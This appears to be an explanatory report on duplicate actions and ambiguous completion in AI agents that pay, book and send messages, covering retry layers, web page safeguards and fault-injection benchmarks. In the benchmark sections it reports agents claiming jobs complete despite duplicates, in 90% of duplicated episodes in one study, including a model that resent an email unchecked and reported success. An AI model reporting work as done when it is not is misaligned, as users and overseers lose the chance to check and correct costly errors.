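# Reliability Targets for AI Agents That Buy, Book, Send and Pay: Duplicate Actions and Ambiguous Completion

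## Actions that change the world and requests whose outcome is unknown

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a page or submitting a payment, and surrounding software (the harness) carries them out. People and companies now use agents to place orders, book travel, move money and send messages. Each of these jobs involves sending a request over a network to someone else's computer. Sometimes the reply comes late or not at all, and the agent cannot determine whether the request went through. A reliability target sets how often an agent may mistakenly repeat an action or leave it undone.

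Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book one hotel room for $200. The agent enters the card details and presses "Pay". A minute later the page is still loading, with no confirmation number or error message. If the agent presses "Pay" again, the traveller may end up with two rooms and a $400 bill. If it closes the page instead, she may arrive at the hotel without a booking.

### Reads, writes and side effects

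Agents reach a service in two ways. A browser agent uses the same web pages that people use, reading the screen or the page's code, clicking and typing. A transaction agent calls the service directly, sending a structured request ("charge this card $200") to an interface that the service offers to other programs. When the outcome of a request is unclear, the browser agent sees a loading wheel that keeps turning. The transaction agent gets an error code, such as 500 ("internal server error"), or a timeout. A timeout is generated on the agent's own side when it stops waiting, so it contains no information from the service.

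An agent takes a read-only action only to obtain information, such as a list of room prices or a bank balance. A write is a request intended to cause a side effect, which is any change outside the agent, such as a charge, a booking, an email or a deleted record. For browser agents, the distinction can be unclear because some pages change something as soon as someone opens them. For example, opening the unsubscribe link in a newsletter may immediately remove the reader from the mailing list.

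Repeating a read-only action normally just takes a little time. Repeating a write is safe only if the write is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the checkout date to Friday" is idempotent, but "Add one night" and "Pay" are not. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a test environment of six simulated services that follow common commercial conventions. Most of its writes are not idempotent by default. Every successful call to publish a post, open a support ticket or send an email creates a new one, unless the request carries an identifier that lets the service detect a repeat. A few of its writes are idempotent, including refunds, where a second refund of the same charge changes nothing, and "upserts", database commands that insert a row if it is missing and otherwise update it.

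Even an idempotent write is safe to repeat only if nobody else has changed the same record in the meantime. If a traveller moves her checkout date from Friday to Saturday, and a delayed copy of the agent's earlier request for Friday then arrives, the date changes back to Friday.

### Why silence is not failure

At least four different sequences of events could leave a page hanging, and they call for different next steps. A person whose page has hung tends to assume that nothing happened.

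| What happened on the hotel's side | Result if the agent pays again | Result if the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | One room, as intended | No room |
| The booking went through and the reply got lost | Two rooms | One room, unconfirmed |
| The booking is still running | Two rooms, once the first attempt finishes | One room, some time later |
| The card charge went through, the reservation did not | Possibly two charges for one room | One charge, no room |

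The agent should pay again in the first row and stop in the second and third. Neither action is adequate in the last row.

An agent cannot tell from a timeout whether the service never ran the request, ran it and lost the reply, or has yet to finish it. Li calls this observation equivalence. Two hidden outcomes are equivalent if they produce the same response with the same probability, and if every query the agent makes before the effect becomes visible also returns the same answer. Li tested whether language models still pick up some clue by running them in pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of the pairs. Two runs of the same world agreed in 82% of cases, so changing the hidden outcome did not make first moves differ more often than rerunning the same world did.

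A task can be left half done because it often depends on services run by several companies. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies a customer, using a service run by a different operator for each step. Any step can stall on its own, and an update to a batch of records may change some of them and then return an error. Starting the whole task over would repeat whatever had already succeeded, including any notice already sent to the customer. Nothing on the agent's own computer can force the separate services to succeed or fail together.

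An explicit error can also leave the outcome unknown. A server can complete a booking, crash while composing the reply and send back a 500 error. A message that the card number is invalid normally means that no charge took place, but a general failure code does not show whether the failure came before or after the action took effect. A normal reply does not prove that the action happened only once, either. Networks and queues sometimes deliver one request to the service twice, and the agent can then receive an ordinary success message for a room that the hotel has booked twice.

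All of these are cases of ambiguous completion, where the available evidence does not show whether a write has taken effect or, if it hasn't, whether it still will. A later query can resolve some of these cases, but provably cannot resolve others.

### The Two Generals and the remote procedure call

In 1975, E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published the standard puzzle illustrating the limits of this situation, with gangsters as its characters. Jim Gray gave it its present name, the Two Generals problem, in 1978. Two armies camp in separate valleys near a city. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at nine" but cannot count on his ally until he hears back, so the ally sends a confirmation. The ally is then in doubt, because the confirmation may not have arrived.

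The generals cannot solve this problem by sending more confirmations. Suppose some fixed exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and consider the shortest exchange that does. Its last message might be lost. The sender cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way, and the other general must therefore attack even if he never receives it. But then the last message was unnecessary and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

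A hotel booking has weaker requirements than the two generals problem. The hotel can hold the room without ever learning that the agent received the confirmation, and the two sides need not act at the same moment. The result therefore still allows reliable booking, although it shows that no number of acknowledgements will leave both sides certain. Repeating a request until an answer arrives can work well, provided that the hotel's system treats the repeated requests as one request.

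*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a working system, built at Xerox, that let a program on one machine run a procedure on another as if it were local. Most direct calls from agents to services have the same basic form. The system guaranteed that if a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call ended in an error, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

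The first part depends on records kept by the receiving machine. Every call carries an identifier consisting of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that only goes up. The receiver keeps a table of the last number it has handled from each caller, and discards as a duplicate any packet whose number is no higher than the one in the table. The sender's software can therefore retransmit a packet as often as needed without running the procedure again. The receiver can clear an idle entry once late copies are no longer a risk, and the suggested wait is about five minutes.

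Birrell and Nelson's design set no time limit on a call. The caller waited, for hours if necessary, as long as the remote machine kept answering periodic probes, and gave up only when the machine or the network stopped responding. Web pages and agent harnesses commonly give up after a fixed interval, even though the server may still be processing the request. The third row of the table, a booking still in progress, is therefore much more common for an agent at the hotel's payment page than it was at Xerox.

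The other difference is who repeats the call. The Xerox table caught copies of a single call. If a user received an error and issued the call again, it got a new sequence number, so the receiver had no reason to reject it. Similarly, when an agent presses "Pay" a second time, the underlying system treats it as a new purchase. Zhu and colleagues connect this with the end-to-end argument, an older principle of network design. Under this principle, a guarantee about an application's effects needs support from the endpoints where those effects happen, and a more reliable network between them cannot replace that support.

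### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Programmers classify remote calls by how many times the caller can assume the procedure runs. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* lists the three usual options. Under at-most-once execution, the procedure runs once or not at all. Under at-least-once, it runs one or more times, typically because the caller repeats the request until an answer comes. Under exactly-once, it runs one time. ONC+, Oracle's own package for remote calls, provides at-least-once execution and pairs it with idempotent procedures, which can run more than once without harm.

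A traveller wants a room booked exactly once. If an agent presses "Pay" once and never retries, its own actions follow an at-most-once policy, and some travellers will end up without a room. An agent that keeps pressing until it sees a confirmation number follows an at-least-once policy, which will leave some travellers with two rooms.

The phrase "exactly once" is useful only as a description of effects at the receiving service. People sometimes conclude from the Two Generals problem that "exactly once" is impossible, because they take it to describe message delivery. If a booking request reaches a hotel four times but produces one reservation, because the hotel's system recognised the last three as copies, the booking still counts as exactly once. A request that arrives once but triggers two charges through a fault in the hotel's software does not.

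Li defines success using two counts for each effect that a task requires. The first, *x*, is the number of times the effect took place over the whole job, including any instances later reversed. The second, *ℓ*, is the number of instances still standing at the end. The task succeeds if every *ℓ* reaches its required count and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It is an exactly-once success if, in addition, no *x* exceeds its required count.

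In the hotel case the required count is one. If the agent pays twice, notices, and obtains a refund and a cancellation for the second room, then *ℓ* = 1 and *x* = 2. The traveller has her room at the right price, but the job still contains a duplicate side effect. The duplicate matters because her card carried $400 of charges for some days. If she had only $300 of credit available before the booking, the second charge may have failed or blocked another one. A count based only on the final state would give full marks to an agent that regularly double-books and reverses the duplicates afterwards.

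### Reversible, compensable and irreversible writes

How much a duplicate action matters depends largely on how hard it is to undo. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) divides the actions of database systems into three groups. Some, such as operations on temporary files, need no undoing. The system can and must undo ordinary database changes if the transaction they belong to fails. Nobody can undo the third group, which Gray calls real actions and illustrates with cash dispensers and airplane wings. He also puts commitment, the moment at which a transaction becomes final, in this group. After commitment, only a further, compensating transaction can alter the result. For example, a company that has underpaid someone makes another payment for the difference. Gray likens this to the accountants' rule that a mistake stays in the books and a new entry corrects it.

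An agent that works through other people's services is nearly always past Gray's point of commitment. Once the hotel's server has accepted the booking, the agent cannot roll it back itself and can only take further actions. These differ in how much they restore and what they cost, and three classes are enough for setting targets.

A reversible write is one that a later action can undo completely, with negligible effort or expense. Examples are putting a book in an online shopping basket and moving a file to another folder. A compensable write is one that a later action can offset but not completely undo. For example, a hotel cancels the room but keeps a fee, or a shop refunds a card payment but the money takes a week to arrive. An irreversible write is one that no later action can undo or usefully offset, such as sending an email or permanently deleting the only copy of a photograph.

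Reversibility and idempotence are separate properties. Deleting the only copy of a photograph is idempotent, because a second deletion does no further harm, but a mistaken first deletion can't be undone. Saving a draft twice may leave a spare copy, which the owner can delete, so that action is reversible but not idempotent. Writes with neither property, such as sending an email to a customer, are the ones to worry about.

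A "delete" or "cancel" button does not always undo an action. Zhu and colleagues point out that deleting a draft can restore the earlier state, but deleting the record of a message does not retract it once someone has received it. They therefore require the provider to declare whether an action is reversible, rather than inferring this from a deletion that appears to work. A compensating action is also a write, so a refund request can hang just as the payment did. It can also damage whatever depends on the original action. If an agent has booked two rooms by mistake and already sent the first booking's number to the airport shuttle, it should cancel the second.

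The class of a write changes with time. A customer who orders shoes can usually cancel for free until the parcel ships. After that she can return them, though she may have to pay postage and wait. Once the return period ends, the shop doesn't have to take them back. The order has then passed through all three classes, although nobody changed it. A hotel booking with free cancellation until the evening before arrival changes class only once, at that deadline. The class also depends on circumstances. A spare $200 room is easy to cancel under a flexible rate and impossible to cancel under a non-refundable one, even though the agent took the same action in both cases.

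The cancellation period runs whether or not anyone knows there is something to cancel, which is a problem when completion is ambiguous. A duplicate may cost nothing if someone notices it within the hour, but it may cost the full $200 if no one notices until next month's card statement.

### What a target has to limit

A usable target has to limit four rates together. An agent could easily meet a limit on duplicates alone by never repeating a request, but that would leave some travellers without a room.

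The duplicate rate is the share of writes whose effect happened more often than intended, including extras that were later refunded or cancelled. The omission rate is the share of required effects that did not happen, or did not happen often enough. The unresolved rate is the share of cases the agent closes without establishing the outcome, whether it says so in its report or hands the matter to a person. Zhu and colleagues accept that a task may legitimately stay unresolved when the service offers no trustworthy way to tell a pending effect from a finished one, and they count such tasks separately from both completion and successful compensation. Someone still has to find out what happened, for example by phoning the hotel, so an agent that referred every slow page to its owner would be of little use.

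The false-completion rate is the share of cases in which the agent reports the job as done although a required effect is missing or a duplicate remains. Li calls this overclaiming and found that agents reported completion in 90% of the test episodes in which they had duplicated something. Often the agents could see nothing that contradicted the report, as when the transport delivered a request twice and the service returned a normal success. A false report is harmful partly because it removes the reason to check. A traveller who is told that the booking could not be confirmed can ring the hotel while cancellation is still free, but probably won't ring if told it is booked.

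One booking can count under more than one of these rates, and most changes to an agent's behaviour lower one rate but raise another. If the agent presses "Pay" again after a minute, it recovers bookings whose first request never arrived but duplicates those whose first request did. If it refers the case to the traveller instead, it avoids both errors for the moment but leaves more cases unresolved.

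## How one instruction becomes two actions

An agent that presses "Pay" once for a hotel booking can still send several payment requests, because the software between the model and the hotel resends messages. Most resending is useful, since networks lose messages and a second attempt usually gets through. But resending a payment request is risky, especially when several programs do it independently.

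### The layers between the model and the hotel

*Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016), a discussion draft for engineers who write internet standards, distinguishes three ways a web request can be repeated. In a user retry, someone presses a button again or reloads a page. In an automatic retry, the sending program resends the request without asking the user. In a replay, the network delivers the same packets twice, and the sending program may not detect it.

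TCP, the protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, resends lost packets but, as Nottingham notes, also suppresses the extra copies, so ordinary packet loss does not cause replays. Replays can happen with faster ways of opening a connection, such as TCP Fast Open and the "zero round trip" mode of the encryption protocol TLS 1.3, which put the request in the first packet. Unless the server takes special measures, nothing then guarantees that the same data did not also arrive over another connection. Message queues, which many companies place between a website and the systems behind it, can also repeat requests. A typical queue delivers a booking again if it receives no confirmation that the booking system has dealt with it, so if the confirmation is lost, the system receives the same booking twice.

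Browsers and proxies (servers that forward other machines' requests) sometimes resend a request when a connection drops. HTTP, the protocol they use, labels each request with a method. GET fetches a page, PUT replaces a record, DELETE removes one, and POST submits something new, such as a payment form. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in Mozilla's guide for web developers, GET, PUT and DELETE are idempotent, meaning that a client can safely repeat them, but a client has no such assurance for POST. Under the current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022; RFC 9110), as summarised in ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, a proxy must not automatically retry a non-idempotent request. A client should not either, unless it knows that a repeat is safe or can detect that the original never took effect.

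In standards documents, "should not" allows exceptions, unlike "must not". An early version of the rule was stricter for clients. In a 1997 mailing-list discussion, Holtman quoted wording under which programs must not automatically retry such requests but may offer the choice to a human operator, whose place an agent now often takes.

Software has not always followed the rule. Nottingham reported browsers and proxies that were inconsistent about resending requests, websites where fetching a page changed something, and sites that worked properly only if browsers repeated a POST. He concluded that web applications cannot rely on the rule to guarantee that a request arrives only once. An application that needs to avoid duplicates has to detect them itself.

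A harness normally sends HTTP requests through a software library, which has its own retry policy. A GitHub user, F7502, reported that Resty, a library for the Go programming language, was retrying requests of every method, including POST, and that a repeated POST had caused problems in the user's system. The maintainers replied that they could change the default in version 3.

The harness may add its own retries. To imitate common defaults, Li built a layer that retried timed-out or failed calls up to three times, waiting longer before each attempt, without reporting the retries to the model. This made duplicates much more common. The model sees only one slow but successful payment, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate.

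If the error does reach the model, the model may call the payment tool again or click the button again. Nottingham counts a second press of a form button as a user retry, so HTTP's limits on automatic retries do not apply to it.

A crash can cause a payment to be sent twice even if the model never retries it. Harnesses for long jobs save their progress after each step so that they can resume. If a harness crashes after sending a payment but before saving the result, its last saved state still lists the payment as the next step, so the harness sends it again after restarting. If the harness instead records the payment as done before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves a recorded payment that was never sent. Li describes AgentRewind, which takes the results of outside calls from a log when it replays a job. This prevents it from repeating calls whose results were logged, but not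 a call that was in progress when the harness crashed.

Dividing a job among several agents can also produce duplicates. A main agent might ask one sub-agent to "arrange the hotel" and another to "organise everything for Friday's conference". If each books a room, the traveller ends up with two without any error or retry.

### How retries multiply

Suppose the library makes up to three attempts for each call it receives, the harness makes up to three calls for each action, and the model tries the action up to three times. If no reply ever gets back, the hotel may receive

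3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

The model's record contains three failed payments, but if the hotel carried out every request and only the replies got lost, the traveller would have 27 rooms and a bill for $5,400. A setting of "three retries" normally means one original attempt plus three more, so three layers with that setting can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

These are upper limits. If each request independently has a probability *p* of getting no reply, the average number sent is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶, or (1 − *p*²⁷)/(1 − *p*). This is 1.1 requests when *p* is 10%, 2 when it is 50% and 9.4 when it is 90%. In practice, failures cluster, because a server that is too slow to answer one request will probably be too slow for the next. The large numbers therefore occur during outages, when many agents are retrying at once.

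HTTP's standards advise clients not to automatically retry a failed automatic retry. Tom Bergan of the Chromium browser project knew of clients that ignored this advice completely (quoted in Fielding, 2017, on the HTTP working group's mailing list). Even a client that follows the advice controls only its own attempts. The harness above it usually receives a single error and cannot tell whether it followed one request or three. Allowing retries in only one of the three layers would reduce the maximum from 27 requests to three.

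### What web pages add

A browser agent faces the same layers, plus a page designed for people. Payment pages can take several seconds to respond to a click, and some show no sign that they have registered it. If the page sends a request for every click, an agent that clicks again pays twice. Yet a second click is sometimes necessary. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on altered websites, including some where a single click only selected an item and a double click was needed to activate it. An agent that learned to double-click on such a site and did the same on an ordinary payment page could book two rooms.

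The agent also works from screenshots, which can be out of date by the time it acts. An interviewee in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) said that an agent often needed around five seconds to click a button. Suppose the hotel's page shows a confirmation two seconds after the screenshot but leaves the "Pay" button in place. Three seconds later, the agent clicks it again because its screenshot still shows an unpaid booking.

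Reloading a page repeats the request that produced it. This is harmless for a list of room prices, which the browser loads with a GET request, but if the page came from submitting a payment form, the browser may submit the form again. Going back to the form and pressing "Pay" again creates a new payment request.

Websites also log users out when they are inactive. If that happens around the time of payment, the agent sees a login page and may then find an empty shopping basket. Shops empty the basket after a successful order, but some also empty it when the session expires. If the agent assumes the order didn't go through, refills the basket and pays, it may buy everything twice.

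Many card payments send the browser to the bank's website for approval and then back to the shop with the result. If the browser never returns to the shop, the bank may have approved the payment while the shop still lists the order as unpaid, with a "Pay now" button beside it. Some shops also receive the result directly from the payment company, so the order may change to "paid" a few minutes later without further action in the browser.

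### Safeguards in web pages

A common defence against people who click twice is to redirect the browser after a submission. The hotel's server accepts the form and replies with the address of a receipt page, which the browser then fetches with a GET. Reloading the receipt repeats only the GET. skill-wiki's *Http Method Semantics*, a reference for programmers, recommends this pattern. It also claims that browsers never retry a POST automatically, which conflicts with Nottingham's observations. The redirect is part of the server's reply, so it doesn't help if the reply gets lost. The browser still has an unanswered POST, and a reload may send it again.

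Browsers usually ask for confirmation before resending a form. The web programming guide connected.app gives the wording as "Are you sure you want to resend this form?" A person who remembers pressing "Pay" can cancel. An agent told to refresh after errors may agree to resend, and the software that controls its browser may answer the prompt before the model sees it.

One-time form tokens give stronger protection. The server hides a random code in each copy of the form and accepts that code only once, so it can reject the second request from a double click or a resubmission. But if the agent opens the form again and submits the new copy, the server receives a new code and treats the request as a new order. Many forms also contain a hidden code that proves the form came from the site. A site may accept that kind of code repeatedly, so the presence of a hidden code does not show that the form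 blocks duplicates.

A page can also disable its "Pay" button after the first click. This stops a quick second click but changes nothing on the server. The button works again after a reload or in another tab, and it stays enabled if the script that disables it fails to load.

### Technical and semantic duplicates

These safeguards check for technical duplicates, which repeat the same request or form. In a semantic duplicate, two different requests carry out the same intention.

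Suppose a payment to a hotel hangs. Because the job is long, the harness summarises the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit. The summary records only that the traveller still needs a room, so the agent makes a new plan and pays for an equivalent room at another hotel. Each hotel has received one valid request, so neither can detect the duplicate, and a technical safeguard at the first hotel cannot prevent it.

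Semantic duplicates can also occur within one service. Language models often phrase the same message differently on a second attempt. If an agent sends "Your invoice is attached" and later "Please find your invoice attached", the customer receives the same notice twice, although the mail server has handled two different emails.

Comparing content can also block actions the user wants, such as booking two identical rooms for two colleagues. *Mind the Web* (2025), a paper on the security of web agents, proposes that an agent track its recent actions and suppress repeated reloads and identical form submissions, mainly to break loops set off by an attacker. It acknowledges that slight variations can get past this check and that the check can interfere with legitimate tasks that involve repetition or retries.

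Whether a second action is a duplicate depends on what the user wanted, which the service usually doesn't know. Li's required counts depend on a precise target for each task, such as exactly one post containing the release version on each named platform. For the traveller, the target would have to be "one room in the city on Friday night", because with "one room at this hotel" the booking at the other hotel would not count as a duplicate.

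### Tests of web agents under faults

Since 2025, several groups have tested how web agents handle faulty pages and connections. Most of their scores measure whether the agent finishes the task, not how many times it acted.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a proxy between agents and the websites of three existing benchmarks. To simulate network errors, the proxy delayed pages by ten seconds and displayed an error page. It also returned HTTP 500 errors, and in other runs it held back a page's scripts so that some buttons looked broken or did nothing. In each case, Kara and colleagues expected the agent to refresh the page, as a person would, and they also tried instructing it to do so. The main experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, and the table gives its task success under network errors.

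| Benchmark | No fault | Network errors | Network errors, with instruction to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (synthetic sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (copies of popular sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42% | 2% | 41% |

On WebArena, agents without the instruction mostly gave up, quickly reporting tasks as infeasible, and the average number of steps fell from 12.6 to 3.2. In a hotel booking, that would be an omission. Adding the instruction restored nearly all the lost success on WebVoyager. But it covers timeouts and all 5xx server errors, with no exception for a page that follows a payment, where it could turn the omission into a duplicate.

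WAREX may create duplicates that its scores do not record. The proxy can forward a request to the website and then replace the reply with an error, so the agent never receives the acknowledgement. Kara and colleagues measured success, time, cost and the number of steps and reloads, but did not count repeated orders. Li likewise notes that WAREX and several similar tests do not track whether a write that appeared to fail took effect.

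One of StressWeb's settings makes clicks and text entries fail at random 35% of the time. A failed click has no effect, so repeating it is the right response. Human testers completed every task in this setting, averaging 10.3 steps instead of 7.0. That is close to the 10.8 steps expected if they repeated each failed action (7.0 ÷ 0.65). The best model, o4-mini, passed 54.0% of the checkpoints, compared with 61.4% on unaltered pages. Training agents on this setting alone would reward them for clicking again whenever nothing seems to happen.

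In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, under 42 kinds of interference, including delays and interruptions. Task success fell in all seven agent systems, by 13.8% to 78.6% of its original level. An agent received credit if at least one of three runs succeeded. That is a reasonable measure of ability, but in real use each of the three runs might charge the card. Wu and colleagues also gave each run a safety score based on a list of unsafe actions and consequences for the task. A second purchase could lower this score if the list included it, but the score does not measure how often duplicates occur.

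Researchers have run similar tests on agents that call services directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues injected faults, of which 30% were timeouts and 25% were HTTP 500 errors. Both can leave an outcome unknown. They wanted to measure how well agents recover from temporary errors.

Refreshing can do harm even when it has no side effects. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-14B, on simulated household tasks carried out through text commands. At one point in each task, they replaced the current scene with what the model had seen two actions earlier. They then continued from the same state twice, with and without a refresh. Across 106 tasks, refreshing turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the model's information was already correct, refreshing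 turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. Both net changes were small enough to be due to chance.

In another set of 75 tasks without any refresh, the model succeeded in 81% with correct information, 72% when the observation was missing and 60% when it was two actions out of date. Outdated information lowered success more than missing information did, which is a reason to worry about old screenshots, although these household tasks involved no web pages. Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to predict when a refresh would help. Using it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% across the conditions, because 11 tasks that had failed now succeeded and two that had succeeded now failed. A refresh in these tasks was only an extra "look" command, whereas reloading a payment page can send the payment again.

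## How often agents duplicate actions

Researchers have measured duplicates by deliberately disrupting the exchange between an agent and a service, then checking whether the agent repeated the action. These tests give a fault-conditional duplicate rate, which is the share of writes that agents duplicate when a specified fault occurs. The rate in everyday use, the field duplicate rate, also depends on how often each fault occurs. Most payments meet no fault, so if agents duplicate 56% of the payments that take effect late, they duplicate a smaller share of all payments.

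These experiments are limited because they used simulated services, which the agents called directly rather than through web pages. The papers are also preprints, so they may not have been peer reviewed.

### The LIMBO experiments

The most detailed results come from LIMBO, the test environment that Li, a Microsoft researcher, built for *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* Its six simulated services publish social media posts, charge customers, manage support tickets, send email, store database rows and deploy software. Li gave the agents office jobs, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice, then notifying the finance department. Li wrote 12 job templates and filled them with different names and amounts. Each instruction ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once.

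In each faulted run, the software interferes with one chosen write. LIMBO has twelve faults:

- Four produce a timeout. The request may never have run, may have run already, may run 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it, or may run after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.
- Two produce an HTTP 500 error, either before or after the write takes effect.
- One interrupts a batch of records halfway through.
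- One is redelivery, in which the service receives and carries out a single request twice.
- Four produce clear errors, such as a message that the agent has sent too many requests. In these cases the write has not happened.

After a fault, the agent can query most of the services, wait, or ask a simulated operator. The operator can see what happened to any write that returned an error, and answers after 15 simulated minutes. When the run ends, a program grades it against an effect ledger, a complete record of the run's side effects. Every model faces the same fault on the same write.

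Li ran 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at a job, using nine models available in September 2026. The rates for each fault come from the first experiment, which used about 7,500 episodes and a minimal harness that added no retries of its own.

### Rates by fault

Li groups six of the models as "frontier": GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, form a second group. The table leaves out the ninth model, GPT-4.1, because a usage quota kept it from finishing all its runs.

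| Fault | What the agent receives | What happened to the write | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | It took effect | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading server error | HTTP 500 | It took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | Timeout | It took effect 90 seconds after sending | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | Success | It took effect twice | 74% | 75% |

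The frontier models almost always handled a lost acknowledgement correctly. After the timeout, they usually queried the service, found that the post or charge already existed, and moved on. Server errors misled them more often, and misled the weaker models in nearly half of cases. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a 500 error, sent the email again without checking, and reported the job as complete.

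Checking whether an action had gone through did not help when the write was still in progress. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the account's recent posts, didn't find the new one, and published it again. The original then went through, leaving two posts. Agents retried within a minute of the timeout in 297 of the late-commit episodes, where the original write completed after the timeout, and 69% of those retries ended in a duplicate.

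Another 123 agents waited at least a minute before retrying, and all of them duplicated the write. Nearly all were using services whose listings take two or three minutes to show a new record. They waited that long after the timeout, but the listing delay starts only when the write takes effect. For example, a post that takes effect after 90 seconds and needs three more minutes to appear is still missing from the listing when an agent checks three minutes after the timeout.

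GPT-6 Astra duplicated actions in 25% of episodes with late commits, compared with 46% to 72% for the other frontier models. In the LinkedIn case, it continued with the rest of the job and asked the operator about the post instead of publishing it again. These rates are uncertain because they come from only 12 job templates. The 95% interval for Astra's 25% runs from 13% to 42%.

The 74% rate for redelivery depends much more on the services than on the models. The agent sees only a normal success, and all eight models in the table had rates of 74% or 75%. That is roughly the share of tested writes that were neither idempotent nor sent with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise repeats and carry out the write at most once. If more of the services had accepted keys, the rate would have been lower.

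Agents rarely duplicated actions when the write had not happened. They did so in 0.4% of episodes with clear errors, and in 0.6% of those where a timeout or 500 error left it unclear whether the request had run, though it had not. Agents completed the job in 99% of these unclear cases, so the frontier models did not avoid duplicates simply by refusing to retry. Runs without faults produced no duplicates.

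Agents showed no sign of taking extra care with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible writes in 6.3%. The difference may be due to chance, but a person would normally check more carefully before resending an email than before saving a second draft.

### The model or the service

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates came from the choice of model and how much from the tool contract. A tool contract is what a service guarantees about a write, including whether it accepts an idempotency key and whether the agent can look up the result. Li measured how well the model, contract and fault type together predict duplicates, then divided that predictive power among the three.

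| Share of the explained variation | Faults that a query can resolve | Faults that a query cannot resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

The first column covers lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and interrupted batches. The second covers late commits and redelivery. A better model therefore helps mainly when the agent can check whether the action has already gone through. If the hotel's payment is still running, or the network has delivered the request twice, changing how the hotel handles repeated requests helps much more than replacing the agent's model.

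These shares depend on which models and services Li included. In a later experiment with only frontier models, the models behaved more alike, so the model accounted for 39% of the explained variation on resolvable faults and the contract for 42%. Li also separated the two types of fault after carrying out the original design, so the split is exploratory. The analysis planned in advance combined all the faults and attributed 56% of the explained variation to the type of fault, 36% to the contract and 9% to the model.

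The rates for individual contracts show the same pattern. Frontier models duplicated writes that accepted an idempotency key in only 1.5% of episodes in which a faulted write took effect, and they supplied the key without being told to in 98% of those episodes. For writes that did not accept a key, the duplication rate was about 30% when the agent could query the result and 13% when it could not. Agents that could not query usually asked the operator, while agents that could query tended to trust an answer that could not yet show the late write. The test conditions favoured asking for help, because Li's operator normally answered and always told the truth.

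Li cites a similar result from another preprint, *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026). Sun tested five models on pairs of software engineering tasks. Both tasks in a pair returned the same timeout, but the write had taken effect in only one. According to Li, the models retried without checking about half the time, unless they could query the status or had a key that stayed the same across attempts.

### Automatic retries

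In a separate experiment, Li found that the hidden retry layer described earlier reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50% across four models and eight kinds of fault. This happened because the layer duplicated every unprotected write whose acknowledgement was lost.

The layer also narrowed the gap between the two models from 20 percentage points to 3. Exactly-once success fell from 79% to 51% for GPT-6 Sol and from 59% to 48% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. One default setting in a company's software could therefore remove most of the benefit of paying for a stronger model.

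An ordinary benchmark would probably show the retry layer as an improvement, because the duplicate actions appeared only in the effect ledger. All four models still completed 100% of jobs after rounding, since an extra charge or post does not prevent a job from being completed. Average tool calls fell from 8.7 to 6.6, and average simulated time fell from 1.7 minutes to 0.7.

When Li limited retries to errors that meant the service had not carried out the request, such as "too many requests", exactly-once success stayed within one percentage point of its original level for every model.

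Li also compared the minimal harness with three products: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Their duplicate rates ranged from 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for the minimal harness. The choice of harness could still matter, since a harness might include a component like the retry layer. Li restricted the products to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same introductory instructions, which removed some of their usual differences.

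### Normal and faulted runs compared

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each job twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. If an agent fails when the acknowledgement is lost, the normal run shows whether it could otherwise do the job. The main study used 12 jobs, including renewing a subscription, sending an international bank transfer and paging an engineer. It tested two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are small and old by current standards.

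Agents succeeded in 2,406 of the 2,880 normal runs (83.5%) and 1,124 of the 2,880 faulted runs (39.0%). Sah and colleagues emphasise a faulted-run success rate of 46.7%, which includes only the 2,406 pairs whose normal run succeeded, so it is not directly comparable with the 83.5% for all normal runs. A faulted run with a duplicate counted as a failure even if the rest of the job was right.

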